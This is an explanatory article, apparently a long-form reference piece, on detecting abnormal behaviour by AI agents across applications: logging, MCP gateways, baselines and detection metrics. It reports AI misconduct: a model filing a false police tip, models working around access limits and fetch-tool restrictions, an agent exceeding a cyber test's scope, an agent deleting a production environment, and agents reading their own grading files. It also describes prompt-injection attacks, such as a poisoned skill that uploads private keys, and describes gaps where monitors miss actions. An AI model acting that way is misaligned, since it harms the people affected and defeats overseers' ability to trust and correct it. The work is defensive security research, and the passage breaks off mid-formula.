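# Detecting abnormal behaviour by AI agents that work across several applications

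## What an agent monitor looks for

Behavioural anomaly detection for AI agents is a security method in which a program learns from past records what an agent normally does, then flags unusual activity for people to examine. An agent here is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Businesses let agents read mail, edit documents, enter payments and post messages, often within a single task and with nobody following each step. Security teams developed the method before such agents existed, to catch intruders and dishonest staff, and it only partly applies to agents.

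In one automated test, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July 2026, the model reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send the Philadelphia police information about unsolved killings, and filled in the tip form for one of them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reprints the text, in which the model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page contained no description of a perpetrator. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

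The tip had little effect. The police later found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The delay angered them, and they called it "unacceptable". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October (Anthropic's own note gives 8 October). Most of the "two-month delay" was therefore a failure of detection, since 72 days passed before the company knew what its model had done and about nine more before it told the police.

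The tip was one of several incidents that Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts into four categories: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, bypassing a token or a fee that restricted access to some data, and using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a web-fetching tool. The company describes the incidents' real-world impact as "minimal".

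### Agents, tool calls and sessions

A language model only produces text, so it needs outside programs, called tools, to act. The model writes a request in a fixed format that names a tool and gives its arguments, which for a mail tool might be the recipient, subject, body and any attachment. The software around the model carries out the request and returns the response as text, which the model uses to choose its next step. A tool call is one such request, with its arguments and the response. A session is all the actions an agent takes on one task, and a trace is the ordered record of a session's steps.

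Developers used to write separate code to connect each agent to each application. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024, replaces much of that code with a common interface. The application side runs a server that lists the available tools and their arguments, and the agent side runs a client that can fetch the list and call any tool on it. This helps a monitor because calls to a mail system and an accounting system arrive in the same format. It also makes it easy for text from one application to steer what the agent does in another.

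A hypothetical company has an administrative agent that handles supplier invoices and staff records. The agent works in four applications (mail, a document store, an accounting system and team chat) and runs 1,000 sessions a day. Two of its sessions follow.

| Step | A normal session | A bad session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mail: read a supplier's message with an invoice | Mail: read a message about an employee's change of address |
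| 2 | Document store: save the invoice | Document store: open the employee's personnel file |
| 3 | Accounting: find the matching purchase order | Document store: enter the new address |
| 4 | Accounting: enter the payment for approval | Mail: send the personnel file to an address outside the company |
| 5 | Team chat: post that the invoice awaits approval | Team chat: post that the record is up to date |

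In the bad session, only step 4 is wrong, because the agent emails an attachment to an outsider after opening a personnel file in step 2. The agent does each of these things every day, so a detector that sees only one of the two applications could let both steps pass.

### What other controls check

Access control determines whether an account may perform an action. Unlike behavioural methods, it acts mainly at the moment of the request and enforces policies written beforehand, according to Okta's *What is UEBA (user and entity behavior analytics)?*. The Philadelphia form was open to anyone, so there was no permission to refuse. The administrative agent misused its access to personnel files and its outgoing mail, but it needs both to do its job.

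A fixed rule forbids a particular act, so it covers only what its author thought of. Anthropic had given its model rules as instructions, without enforcing them in software: no logging in, no creating accounts, no personal data, no purchases, nothing destructive. But those instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's report, as quoted in Bot Mutiny. When someone has foreseen a harm and can state it exactly, a rule is usually the better tool, since it needs no history and anyone can understand why it fired. The invented company should certainly have one against mailing personnel files to outsiders. The rule would still miss an agent that pasted the file's contents into the body of a message, and it would get in the way when the company had a good reason to send a file out.

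Signatures are descriptions of known attacks, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file or a stock phrase that attackers plant in documents, and they catch attacks that repeat. The Philadelphia tip had no attacker behind it and contained nothing for a signature to match. A filter that judges one message at a time would have done little better, because the tip reads like an ordinary, rather vague message from a member of the public. The problem only becomes visible when someone compares the tip with the page the model had just read and finds that the description the tip mentions does not exist.

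Anomaly detection compares an agent's behaviour with its own past record. The baseline is a statistical description of the agent's normal behaviour, and the anomaly score measures how far an action or session departs from it. In the bad session, the score might rise because the agent had never mailed anything to that address, or because an address change had never led to an outgoing attachment in its past sessions. The method can therefore flag actions that nobody foresaw. However, the score measures how unusual an action is, not how harmful, and the detector needs past behaviour to compare with. According to Okta, a reliable baseline takes weeks to months to build.

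Commercial products for agents combine the approach with others. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service that reads an agent's reasoning traces, tool interactions and execution flows, whereas conventional tools scan code or watch traffic at the edge of a network. Lightweight statistical models flag unusual sessions, a more compute-intensive analysis gives a verdict on those sessions with an explanation in plain language, and a final layer checks individual tool calls and their parameters. All of this runs outside the agent, so the agent does not have to wait. That is sensible for most work, but such a service, used alone, would report the mailed personnel file only after it had been sent.

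### Where the method comes from

The idea goes back at least to Dorothy Denning's 1987 paper *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, which proposed that break-ins and misuse would appear as abnormal patterns in a computer's audit records. A monitoring system would keep a statistical profile of each user's habits and compare new activity with it. This could expose an intruder who logs in with a stolen password, because the intruder probably does not behave like the password's owner.

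Later products applied this to office staff under the name user behaviour analytics. The research firm Gartner coined "user and entity behavior analytics", or UEBA, in 2015, after the field had widened to include devices, applications and networks. According to Okta, a UEBA system keeps baselines for individuals, for peer groups such as people in the same job, and for the whole organisation, and often merges several anomalies into one risk event so that reviewers have less to check. Okta also says UEBA produces far fewer false alarms than fixed rules, but it gives no figures and is itself a security vendor.

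UEBA fits agents poorly because several of its signals, such as unusual login locations, odd working hours and changes in typing patterns, mean little for a program that runs in a data centre around the clock. That leaves the agent's work to monitor: the tools it calls, their order, and the contents that go in and out. This work can vary as much as a person's, and unlike an employee's habits, an agent's behaviour can change completely because of one sentence in an incoming message.

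### What can lie behind an anomaly

The trace of the bad session shows that a personnel file went to an outside address, but not why. At least five explanations would fit.

The message in step 1 might have contained an instruction to the agent, perhaps in white text that a human reader wouldn't notice. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection. It works because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and can mistake one for the other. Google Cloud classifies it as "tool misuse", along with dangerous chains of tools and tampered parameters. That category describes what the agent did, so whoever investigates an alert still has to find the cause.

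Abnormal behaviour may also mean that somebody has stolen the agent's credentials and is using its account. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a similar case. It reports that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, the password that one program presents to another, and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. These contractors were using models directly, rather than controlling somebody's agent from outside, but the difficulty for a monitor is the same because the key is valid even when the work is unauthorised. The access path stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic learned of it in April 2026 from an outside tip and then contained it within 90 minutes.

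The third possibility is misconduct by the model itself. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog uses "agentic misalignment" for cases in which a model pursues its own motivation against the user's instructions, such as by altering records or hiding a code change. Models also overstep while pursuing their assigned task. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) told Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

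Malfunction can be hard to separate from misconduct. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) recounts how a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025. The agent decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the production environment, the live system that customers use. The outage lasted 13 hours. No part had broken, and Bollinger and colleagues describe the system as working as designed, but its judgement was bad. The Philadelphia tip is also hard to classify. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone, though it says its view may change. It attributes most of the other incidents in its report to "persistence", a model's habit of working around a restriction when it should stop.

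Finally, the work may have changed for a good reason. Suppose the invented company hires an outside pension adviser, and the head of personnel asks the agent to send the adviser 60 files in an afternoon. Any reasonable detector would give this a high score because nothing like it has happened before, even though it is what the company wants.

Harmful behaviour can also look normal. The agent's whole task was to try things out on web pages, so filling in a form was probably routine, and a baseline built only on its tool calls might have scored the false tip as normal. The harm lay in the form's purpose and the false information the model typed into it.

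### Counting hits and false alarms

Unusual behaviour and harmful behaviour only partly overlap, so a detector will flag some harmless sessions and miss some harmful ones. A few standard measures describe these errors. Suppose reviewers have checked 1,000 sessions of the administrative agent and know which were bad. The counts in this example are invented, and bad sessions are far more common than a company should expect so that the figures are whole numbers.

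| | Detector flags it | Detector does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad sessions | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Normal sessions | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all sessions that are harmful or faulty, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of bad sessions that the detector flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of normal sessions that it wrongly flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are bad, here 16 of 65, or about 25%, so a reviewer opens roughly three normal sessions for each bad one. Accuracy, the share of sessions that a detector classifies correctly, is close to useless here because a detector that never flagged anything would score 98%.

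A monitor's recall should be reported with its false positive rate. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has built tooling that blocked all of the described cases in the company's tests. That is perfect recall on cases known in advance, but a tool that blocked every web request would also achieve it, so the result means little without a count of the harmless actions the tooling blocks.

All these figures except the base rate depend on the alert threshold, the score above which the detector flags a session. With a lower threshold, the detector catches more bad sessions but also flags more normal ones. Researchers often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad session scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better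 than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The 20 bad and 980 normal sessions form 19,600 pairs, and if the bad session scores higher in 18,032 of them, the AUROC is 0.92. A detector with a high AUROC can still overwhelm reviewers with false alarms, because AUROC does not depend on the base rate, while precision falls as bad sessions become rarer.

Real base rates vary enormously with what one counts and where. In AISI's hacking test, about one run in five went wrong. Severe incidents were far rarer in a scan described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic ran the scan after Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It covered roughly 481 million transcripts, the company's records of what its models did. An automated first stage looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts,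 just under 2%, to Claude for review. The scan found the four incidents that the company already knew about and no others as severe, a rate of one per 120 million transcripts. That rate covers only cases of similar or worse severity, so lesser misbehaviour must have been more frequent.

Recall is the hardest of these numbers to measure outside a test, because nobody has a list of the incidents that everyone missed. Anthropic got a partial measure of its own recall in August 2026, when a fourth incident surfaced while staff were assembling transcripts to share with METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts had found the other three, giving it a recall of three out of four known incidents. The transcript containing the fourth was never scanned, because it was in a set that the search used to gather transcripts had left out.

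## Collecting activity records and tying them to one agent

Like Anthropic's scan, a monitor for the administrative agent can find incidents only in the records it receives. It can connect the personnel file in step 2 with the outgoing mail in step 4 only if the records show that one agent handled both in the same session.

### Four places to observe an agent

| Place | What it shows | What it misses | Could the agent alter it? | Privacy and storage |
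|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own traces | Model calls, tool calls, the session | What happens inside the programs the agent starts | Yes, if it can reach the log or its settings | Small without message text, large and sensitive with it |
| Tool gateway | Each call through the relay, with arguments and response | Any action that takes another route | No, but it may find a way round | Moderate, and sensitive if it keeps arguments |
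| Application audit logs | What changed in the application | The session and the reason | Only with administrator rights | Small, but they name employees |
| Operating system and network | Programs, files and connections | The purpose, and the contents of encrypted traffic | Hardly, if the recorder runs out of its reach | Very large, and may cover everyone on the machine |

OpenTelemetry is an open format for the records that programs produce about their own work. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists fields for the agent's identifier and version, the model, the conversation and the type of operation. It leaves out message text by default and warns that the text probably contains personal data. A company that keeps the default can see that an agent sent an email but not what the email said, which makes some harms harder to detect. Google's service for agents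 requires captured prompts and responses.

The fields are also changing. The database vendor Greptime (2026) reported that the conventions were still in development in May 2026, with no public timetable for a stable version, and that an earlier release had renamed the field for the model's provider. The fields for MCP calls have moved to a separate repository, according to OpenTelemetry's *MCP* page. A monitor that searches for an old field name may find nothing and raise no error.

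The software around the model writes these traces. An agent that can run commands under the same account as that software might delete the traces or turn off tracing, so it is safer to copy them to another machine as the agent works.

A tool gateway relays an agent's tool calls, and a company can record them there. Since July 2026, each web request in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has carried the method and the tool's name in its headers (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so a gateway can log which tool the agent called without reading the request body. *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) also lists support for headers built from a tool's parameters, which would let the hypothetical company log a payment's amount but not its other details. However, the agent can bypass the gateway if it has another way into an application, such as a browser or a saved password.

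An audit log is an application's own record of who did what in it, and when. It is usually the best evidence of what changed, since an agent's trace may describe a payment that the accounting system rejected. However, a company's audit logs don't cover services that the company doesn't run. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case that OpenAI disclosed, in which an agent already had the right data on its own machine but uploaded it to a public text-sharing site just to get a web address that its browser tool could cite.

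Records from the operating system and the network could have revealed that upload. They would add little about the administrative agent's ordinary work, because its four applications run elsewhere and traffic to them is encrypted. The network record would contain a connection to the mail service but not the attachment. These records are much more useful for agents that run programs on a computer.

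### AgentSpy and MAScope

Bühler and colleagues built AgentSpy for agents of that kind. It runs the agent in a small virtual machine and records the system calls made by the agent and every program it starts. System calls are requests to the operating system, for example to open a file, start another program or connect to a network.

In one example, an attacker has altered a skill for checking citations. A skill is a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for one kind of task. The attacker has added a line instructing the agent to run a script that supposedly refreshes a cache. The script uploads the user's private keys to an outside server and then performs the expected citation check. The agent's own trace contains a single tool call that finished without error, while the system calls include opening a key file and connecting to the server.

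The researchers tested fixed rules on such records with five kinds of attack, running each five times with the malicious instruction and five times without. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction, and AgentSpy caught 14 of them. All four misses were backdoors, in which the script added an attacker's address to a code repository's settings. The agent had permission to change those settings, and the harm would come only if it later sent code to that address. AgentSpy raised no alert in the 32 runs without an attack, but with so few runs, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 9%, or some 90 false alarms a day at the invented company.

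AgentSpy can also compare whole runs. It counts the commands, files and hosts that each run used, and rates similarity from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same resources in the same proportions). With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, three runs of the same task scored 0.60 on average, compared with 0.30 for sets that mixed in runs of a very different task. So an agent's behaviour varies a lot even when it repeats a task, and a baseline has to allow for that. An agent can also produce a correct result while behaving abnormally. Across three models, there were 88 pairs of model and task in which all three runs passed the task's tests. In 16 of those pairs, the agent did something unrelated to the task at least once, and in six of the 16 it read the files used to grade its work.

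Bühler and colleagues found no significant slowdown from the recording, though with ten runs per condition they could only have detected a large one. To limit the size of the logs, AgentSpy leaves out frequent calls that don't refer to a file, program or host.

System calls don't show which task the agent was working on. In *Abstracting and Tracking Semantic Flow among Agents for Threat Detection*, Wei, Shen and colleagues present MAScope, which combines system calls with the agents' own records of messages and tool calls. MAScope converts both into events that record who acted, the operation, its object and the time. It matches events from the two sources using synchronised clocks and shared identifiers, such as process numbers, file paths and network addresses.

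In the researchers' case study, one agent downloads a configuration document, a second reads it and updates a script, and a third runs the script, which sends a private key to an outside server. Each agent appears to do its usual job, but the joined record connects the download to the theft of the key. The conference poster reports only this case and does not measure accuracy or overhead, so it shows only that records can be joined this way.

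### Joining the records step by step

The invented company has to do something similar with its gateway and four audit logs. It first maps each format to one event schema, a fixed list of fields with fixed meanings. For example, the mail log may have a "sender" field and the accounting log a "posted by" field, and both become "account used".

One payment can leave two or three records at the gateway because the client sometimes has to repeat a call. Under the July version of MCP, a tool that needs a confirmation returns a request for input, and the client then repeats the original call with the answer attached. The client also has to send the call again, under a new identifier, if the connection breaks before the response arrives. A field in each response shows whether it is a finished result or a request for input, so the company can recognise repeats caused by confirmations. After a broken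 connection, the company should check the accounting log, because the agent may have entered the payment twice.

The next step is to align the clocks. Suppose the agent opened the personnel file at 10:02:14 and sent the mail at 10:02:31, but the document store's clock runs 30 seconds fast. The document store then records the access at 10:02:44, after the mail, and a detector that looks for a file access followed by a message misses the sequence. To correct this, the company can take calls that both the gateway and the document store recorded, subtract the gateway's time from the document store's for each call, and use the median difference as the clock's error.

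Every call also needs a session identifier, which the company has to create when a task starts. MCP's own session identifier, removed in the July version, belonged to a connection with one server, so it could not have linked mail activity to accounting activity. MCP documents a place for identifiers like the company's in each request's metadata, following OpenTelemetry's conventions. The software around the model should attach the identifier, because the model might copy it wrongly or follow an injected instruction to change it.

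Most applications probably won't write that identifier into their audit logs. The gateway can instead store the reference number that the application returns, such as a message or payment number. The same number appears in the audit log, so the company can match the gateway's record to the log entry without relying on timestamps.

Finally, the company links the agent's accounts, which may include a mailbox, a service account in the document store, a key for the accounting system and a bot name in team chat. A table lists them all under one agent identifier, with the dates each account was in use.

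### When the log names a person

That table is hard to keep when an agent uses a person's credentials. Suppose Anna Berg, head of personnel at the invented company, lets the agent use her mailbox. The mail log for one morning lists two messages under her name: 90417, sent with an attachment to an outside address, and 90418, sent to a colleague half a minute later.

The gateway recorded a call in session 0412 that returned the number 90417, so the agent sent that message. The gateway has no record for message 90418. Berg may have written it, but the agent could also have reached her mailbox by another route, or a thief could be using her credentials. A missing gateway record is therefore weak evidence that a human acted. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, make a similar point about a notice that employees must accept on screen. The log entry shows that some code ran under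 the employee's identity, not that the employee read the notice.

Shared credentials also make the baseline unreliable. If Berg writes to outside advisers every week, a baseline built from the mail log would mix her habits with the agent's, and the agent's message to an outsider would look ordinary.

If the agent has its own account, its actions appear in the log under its own name. The company can give it fewer permissions than Berg has, and can shut it off without locking her out. But the log may not show who the agent was working for, so a good record contains both names. Even a separate account only shows which credential was used, and somebody may have stolen it.

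### What a usable event contains

The following record describes step 4 of the bad session, in which the agent mailed the personnel file. The values are invented.

| Field | Value | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Event identifier | e-88213 | Removes duplicates |
| Time (UTC) | 17 November 2026, 10:02:31 | Orders events across applications |
| Session and step | s-0412, step 4 | Groups the task and keeps its order if clocks disagree |
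| Agent and version | admin-agent, 3.2 | Selects the baseline and helps explain changes after an update |
| Account used | a.berg | Matches the mail log |
| Acting for | Anna Berg | Shows who is responsible for the task |
| Application and action | Mail, send message | Basic unit of behaviour |
| Object | Attachment, fingerprint 7c1e | Matches the file from step 2 |
| Destination | Outside address, token r-551 | Shows whether the recipient is new |
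| Outcome | Sent | Separates attempts from completed actions |
| Application's reference | Message 90417 | Finds the entry in the audit log |
| Source | Tool gateway | Indicates how far to trust the record |

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from a file's contents, so identical files have identical hashes. Here, the matching hashes provide a data-flow link, which is evidence that a later action used the output of an earlier one. The monitor doesn't have to store the file to make this link. The link would be lost if the agent pasted the file's text into the message.

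### The AEBA draft

Companies that design their own schemas will produce records that don't work with one another's detectors. Sharif (2026) proposes a common format in *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)*. An AEBA event has ten mandatory fields: the format's version, an event identifier, the agent, the host system that runs it, the time, a sequence number, a hash of the agent's previous event, the event's type, its category (such as tool, payment or deployment) and a payload with the details. The agent or its host must sign each event cryptographically so that outsiders cannot forge one.

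The hashes link an agent's events into a chain. If somebody deletes or edits an event in the middle, the next hash no longer matches and the receiver can raise an alert. But an action that the host never recorded leaves no gap in the chain.

None of the ten fields identifies the session or the person the agent acts for. A company would have to put both in the payload, where another product may not read them. The draft recommends rejecting events whose timestamps are more than 300 seconds off. This helps against an attacker resending old events, but the tolerance is too wide to order steps 17 seconds apart, so their order has to come from the sequence number. Because events are numbered per agent, an agent with many sessions at once needs a single place that numbers all its events.

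AEBA is an Internet-Draft, not a standard. Individuals can submit such drafts to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, and a draft expires after six months unless its author renews it. Sharif published the first version in April 2026, and an August revision kept the same mandatory fields. The IETF's status page lists the first version as an individual draft with no publication stream, and the document's notice permits citing it only as "work in progress". Its only worked example is a hypothetical attack, and it reports no tests on real agents.

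### Agents that nobody registered

Unlike the agents discussed so far, some agents are unknown to the company because employees install or write them without asking anyone. These agents don't appear in any table of accounts. In November 2026, Canale and Soulis tested whether they could detect such agents on Windows computers from behaviour alone.

Canale and Soulis base their argument on what they call behavioural twins, two programs that start the same processes and make the same pattern of connections, although one contacts a language model and the other an ordinary web service. If *β* stands for everything observable about a program's behaviour, then *β*(agent) = *β*(twin), and any detector *f* that uses only *β* must give *f*(*β*(agent)) = *f*(*β*(twin)). The detector therefore either misses the agent or wrongly flags the twin. They call this result trivial, and it is, so its importance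 depends on how often ordinary software comes close to being a twin. This happens often on developers' computers, because many development tools hold a web connection open while they run commands.

The researchers built 12 artificial agents and nine harmless workloads, three of which were exact twins of agents, and ran everything five times on one laptop. One rule flagged any script-running program that had an open web connection and had started a command shell. It found nine of the 12 agents but also flagged all three twins and a software installation, giving a precision of 69%. A broader rule, which covered any kind of program, found ten agents and also raised four false alarms, giving a precision of 71%.

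Agent Detector, Canale and Soulis's own tool, also checks which service a program contacts, using a catalogue of 184 entries for language-model services. It found all 12 agents in most runs and flagged none of the harmless workloads. This result overstates the tool's accuracy, because the researchers had corrected it after seeing its errors on the same test, and they scanned within seconds of each agent's start. When they scanned an intermittent agent at random moments, the tool detected it in only 15 of 40 scans. It also missed an agent that reached its model through an unlisted relay, one that ran for five seconds, and one inside a virtual machine.

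The precision figures depend on how many twins the researchers chose to include, and they tested only two simple rules. They acknowledge that a detector that used the timing of model responses might do better. Still, the test is a good reason to keep a register of agents and to search for unregistered ones by the services they contact. Judging whether a known agent is acting strangely is a different problem, because the agent's identity is given.

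### Privacy and storage

Agent Detector collects very little data. It never reads prompts or the contents of files, and it records the name of a variable that holds a key, but not the key itself. This is enough to identify which agent is on a computer, but a monitor needs more data to detect a misdirected personnel file. If the agent uses Berg's mailbox, the monitor may also record Berg's own activity.

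Sharif's draft requires operators to minimise personal data, encrypt stored events, limit how long they keep them and support erasure where the law demands it. Under the draft, operators should preferably use hashes or tokens instead of names where these are enough to match events. Sharif acknowledges that erasing a signed event can break the chain of hashes. A company can reduce this problem by putting only a token in the event and keeping the name in a separate table, from which it can delete the name.

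The storage needed depends mainly on how much text the company keeps. If each step produces one event of one kilobyte, a figure made up for illustration, 1,000 sessions of five steps produce 5 megabytes a day. Recording the model's input takes far more space, because the software typically resends the whole conversation to the model at every step. If each step adds 10 kilobytes to the conversation, a five-step session produces 150 kilobytes of recorded input and a 50-step session produces almost 13 megabytes, unless the logging software removes the repeated text.

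### How gaps appear later

Suppose the company sensibly moves the agent from Berg's mailbox to its own account, but nobody updates the table of accounts. The monitor would then record the agent as two: one that opens personnel files but never sends mail, and a new one that sends mail. If the bad session happened again, the monitor would attribute opening the file to one agent and sending the attachment to the other, so a detector couldn't connect the two actions in a single session. Normal messages would also set off alerts, because the new agent would have no history to compare them with.

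The opposite mistake is to let two agents share a key. They then look like one agent with varied habits, and its baseline becomes so broad that it can hide much misbehaviour. A logging fault can also look like a change in behaviour. If the records from team chat stop for a weekend, the agent seems to have stopped posting.

Agent Detector writes a summary after every scan, even when it finds nothing, so a missing summary means the scanner has failed or been removed. The hypothetical company could also compare records from different sources. If the mail log lists 2,000 messages from the agent's own account in a week and the gateway recorded 1,940, either 60 messages took another route or the gateway failed to log them, and the company should find out which.

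## Building a baseline of normal behaviour

Even with good records, many security teams struggle to establish what is normal for their agents. *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, November 2026) reports on a survey by Abnormal AI, a company that sells behavioural security software. When asked how well their organisations could establish and maintain baselines for agents, nearly half of the security professionals surveyed answered "not at all effective", while about two in five chose very or extremely effective. These are self-ratings, and the answers are not very consistent. About 72% of respondents thought their organisation was better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities than from people, yet only about half kept baselines for agents, while 76% kept them for people's sign-ins.

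### Whose behaviour to model

The hypothetical company could build a single baseline for everything its administrative agent does. Suppose the agent runs 14,000 sessions in 14 days and routinely mails payment confirmations to suppliers.

| Type of task | Sessions | Sessions with an attachment mailed outside | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 12,600 | 3,780 | 30% |
| Staff records | 1,400 | 0 | 0% |
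| All | 14,000 | 3,780 | 27% |

Step 4 of the bad session looks ordinary against a single baseline for the whole agent, because the agent mails attachments to outsiders in more than a quarter of its sessions. It looks abnormal against a separate baseline for staff-records tasks, since the agent has never mailed attachments to outsiders during those tasks. The company should identify the type of task from something an injected instruction can't change, such as the mailbox or form that started the session.

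The company could also split the baseline by the person the agent acts for. This would show when a clerk's request led the agent to open salary files that it normally opens only for Anna Berg, the head of personnel. Splitting by version keeps the behaviour of version 3.2 separate from that of its successor. But each split leaves less data per baseline. Ten users, two types of task and two versions make 40 baselines, many with only a few sessions a day.

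*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a separate policy for each tool in each agent. The system learns from harmless runs which tool calls an agent makes, then raises an alert or stops the agent when a call doesn't fit. For example, a file-reading tool has one policy in a research assistant, which reads office documents, and another in an IT support agent, which reads system settings. A shared policy would let each agent read the other's files.

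Some agents' behaviour may be too varied for a useful baseline. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) learns normal behaviour from one deployed agent's legitimate runs, but limits the method to agents with a specific use. A general assistant does whatever its users think of, so its past sessions are a poor guide to the next one.

### Which features to count

A feature is something the monitor counts or measures in each session. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, used ten that don't depend on particular tools:

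- the number of calls, the number of distinct tools, and the ratio between the two;
- the number of times the agent called the same tool twice in a row;
- the number and share of calls whose tool name suggests a change, such as "send" or "delete";
- the average and maximum number of arguments per call;
- the average and maximum length of the tools' responses.

General features like these are a reasonable start, but they can't distinguish a payment of €50 from one of €50,000. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends choosing measurements that suit the agent, such as outgoing mail and retrievals across customers for a support agent, or commands executed for a coding agent. For the administrative agent, the company might count personnel files opened, payments entered, changes to bank details, and messages to new recipients.

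A feature is risky if outsiders can control it. In Abbasi and colleagues' synthetic data, attacked sessions tended to have shorter tool responses, and the detectors relied heavily on this difference. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to each planted instruction, the recall of a detector that combined the ten features with counts of calls to each tool fell from 77% to 3%. They didn't test whether the longer instructions would still fool an agent, but an attacker who writes the incoming email can make it longer.

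The origin of an argument is harder for an attacker to disguise. Agent-Sentry records whether each value came from the user's request, a trusted source such as the contact list, or an untrusted one such as a received email. If the agent normally takes recipients' addresses from the contact list, an address copied from an incoming message is unusual even when the message sent there looks ordinary. But the agent itself reports where each value came from, and Sequeira and Iqbal don't fully trust those reports. The company could check some of these reports by searching earlier tool responses for the address.

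### How long to watch and how much data to collect

AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting data for two to four weeks. According to its July 2026 white paper, *Agent Behavior Analytics*, the security vendor Exabeam uses about 14 days for most baselines. Some of its detection rules need seven or 28 days, and others need no history.

A four-week learning period can miss a monthly routine. A baseline learned from 1 to 28 November contains no month-end, so a large payment run on the 30th would look abnormal. Any 31 consecutive days include a month-end, so 31 days is a better minimum for an agent that handles invoices. No practical learning period covers annual work such as closing the accounts, so the company should list those tasks in advance.

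The number of sessions matters as much as the number of days. If an action occurs in a share *p* of sessions, the chance that *n* independent sessions contain no example of it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This result is called the rule of three, and it means that an action unseen in *n* sessions may still occur in up to about 3/*n* of sessions, with 95% confidence. An action absent from 1,000 sessions could therefore still have a rate of 0.3%, or three sessions a day at the invented company. For the 1,400 staff-record sessions, the limit is about 0.2%, so a legitimate outgoing attachment could still occur every five days or so.

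The rule assumes that sessions are independent and that behaviour stays the same. A thousand sessions about one supplier's invoices provide much less evidence than a thousand varied ones. A baseline for combinations of actions in several applications requires far more data than one for single actions.

The rule of three also covers only one action at a time, while an agent can do many rare things. An estimate by the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good covers all unseen kinds together. The chance that the next item is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of items. If the agent sent 14,000 messages and 280 recipients got exactly one each, about 2% of future messages will go to someone new. At 1,000 messages a day, an alert for every new recipient would produce about 20 alerts a day, nearly all for harmless messages.

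AgentGuardian shows that a baseline learned from a small sample can reject legitimate behaviour. Abaev and colleagues tested it on two applications, using 60 harmless runs of each for learning and another 40 for testing. It wrongly rejected eight of the 80 harmless test runs, or 10%, and missed two of 20 misleading ones. Half of the false rejections involved unusually long inputs or processing times, and the other half were legitimate sequences of steps that didn't fit the learned ones. Such unfamiliar sequences are unsurprising, since a sequence that never appears in 60 runs could still occur in up to 5% of sessions.

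Too little data can also make a baseline too loose. AgentGuardian generalises past inputs into a text pattern that future inputs must match. With ten samples, the pattern for a file-writing tool accepted almost any text, whereas with 60 it was much narrower. Before using a learned pattern, the company should therefore test it on inputs it ought to reject.

### New agents and peer groups

A new agent has no history from which to build a baseline. AgentGuardian learns one in a staging phase, in which people give the agent valid tasks before its policies take effect. Real mail is more varied than test mail, so a baseline from staging will probably be too narrow. The invented company could follow staging with a few weeks in which the agent prepares payments and messages but a person releases them. This limits the damage the agent can do and produces sessions that somebody has checked.

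Rules that need no history can cover the period before an agent has a baseline. SecurityInfoWatch's *Exabeam Introduces Agent Behavior Verification to Strengthen AI Agent Security Before Deployment* (2026) describes a product from Exabeam that checks an agent's configuration and permissions before deployment. Once the agent is running, rules can detect guardrail violations or attempted prompt injection from the first session.

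Exabeam acknowledges that agents that run for only hours or days never build up enough history for its baselines. A company that starts a fresh copy of the same agent for each task can solve this by treating all the copies as one agent, but that doesn't help with an agent written for a single job.

A new agent can also borrow from a peer group, meaning agents with the same role whose records the company pools into a shared baseline. Borrowing is quick, but the shared baseline fits each agent less well than its own would. A common compromise gives the peers less weight as the agent's own history grows:

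estimated share = (*k* + *m* × *q*) / (*n* + *m*)

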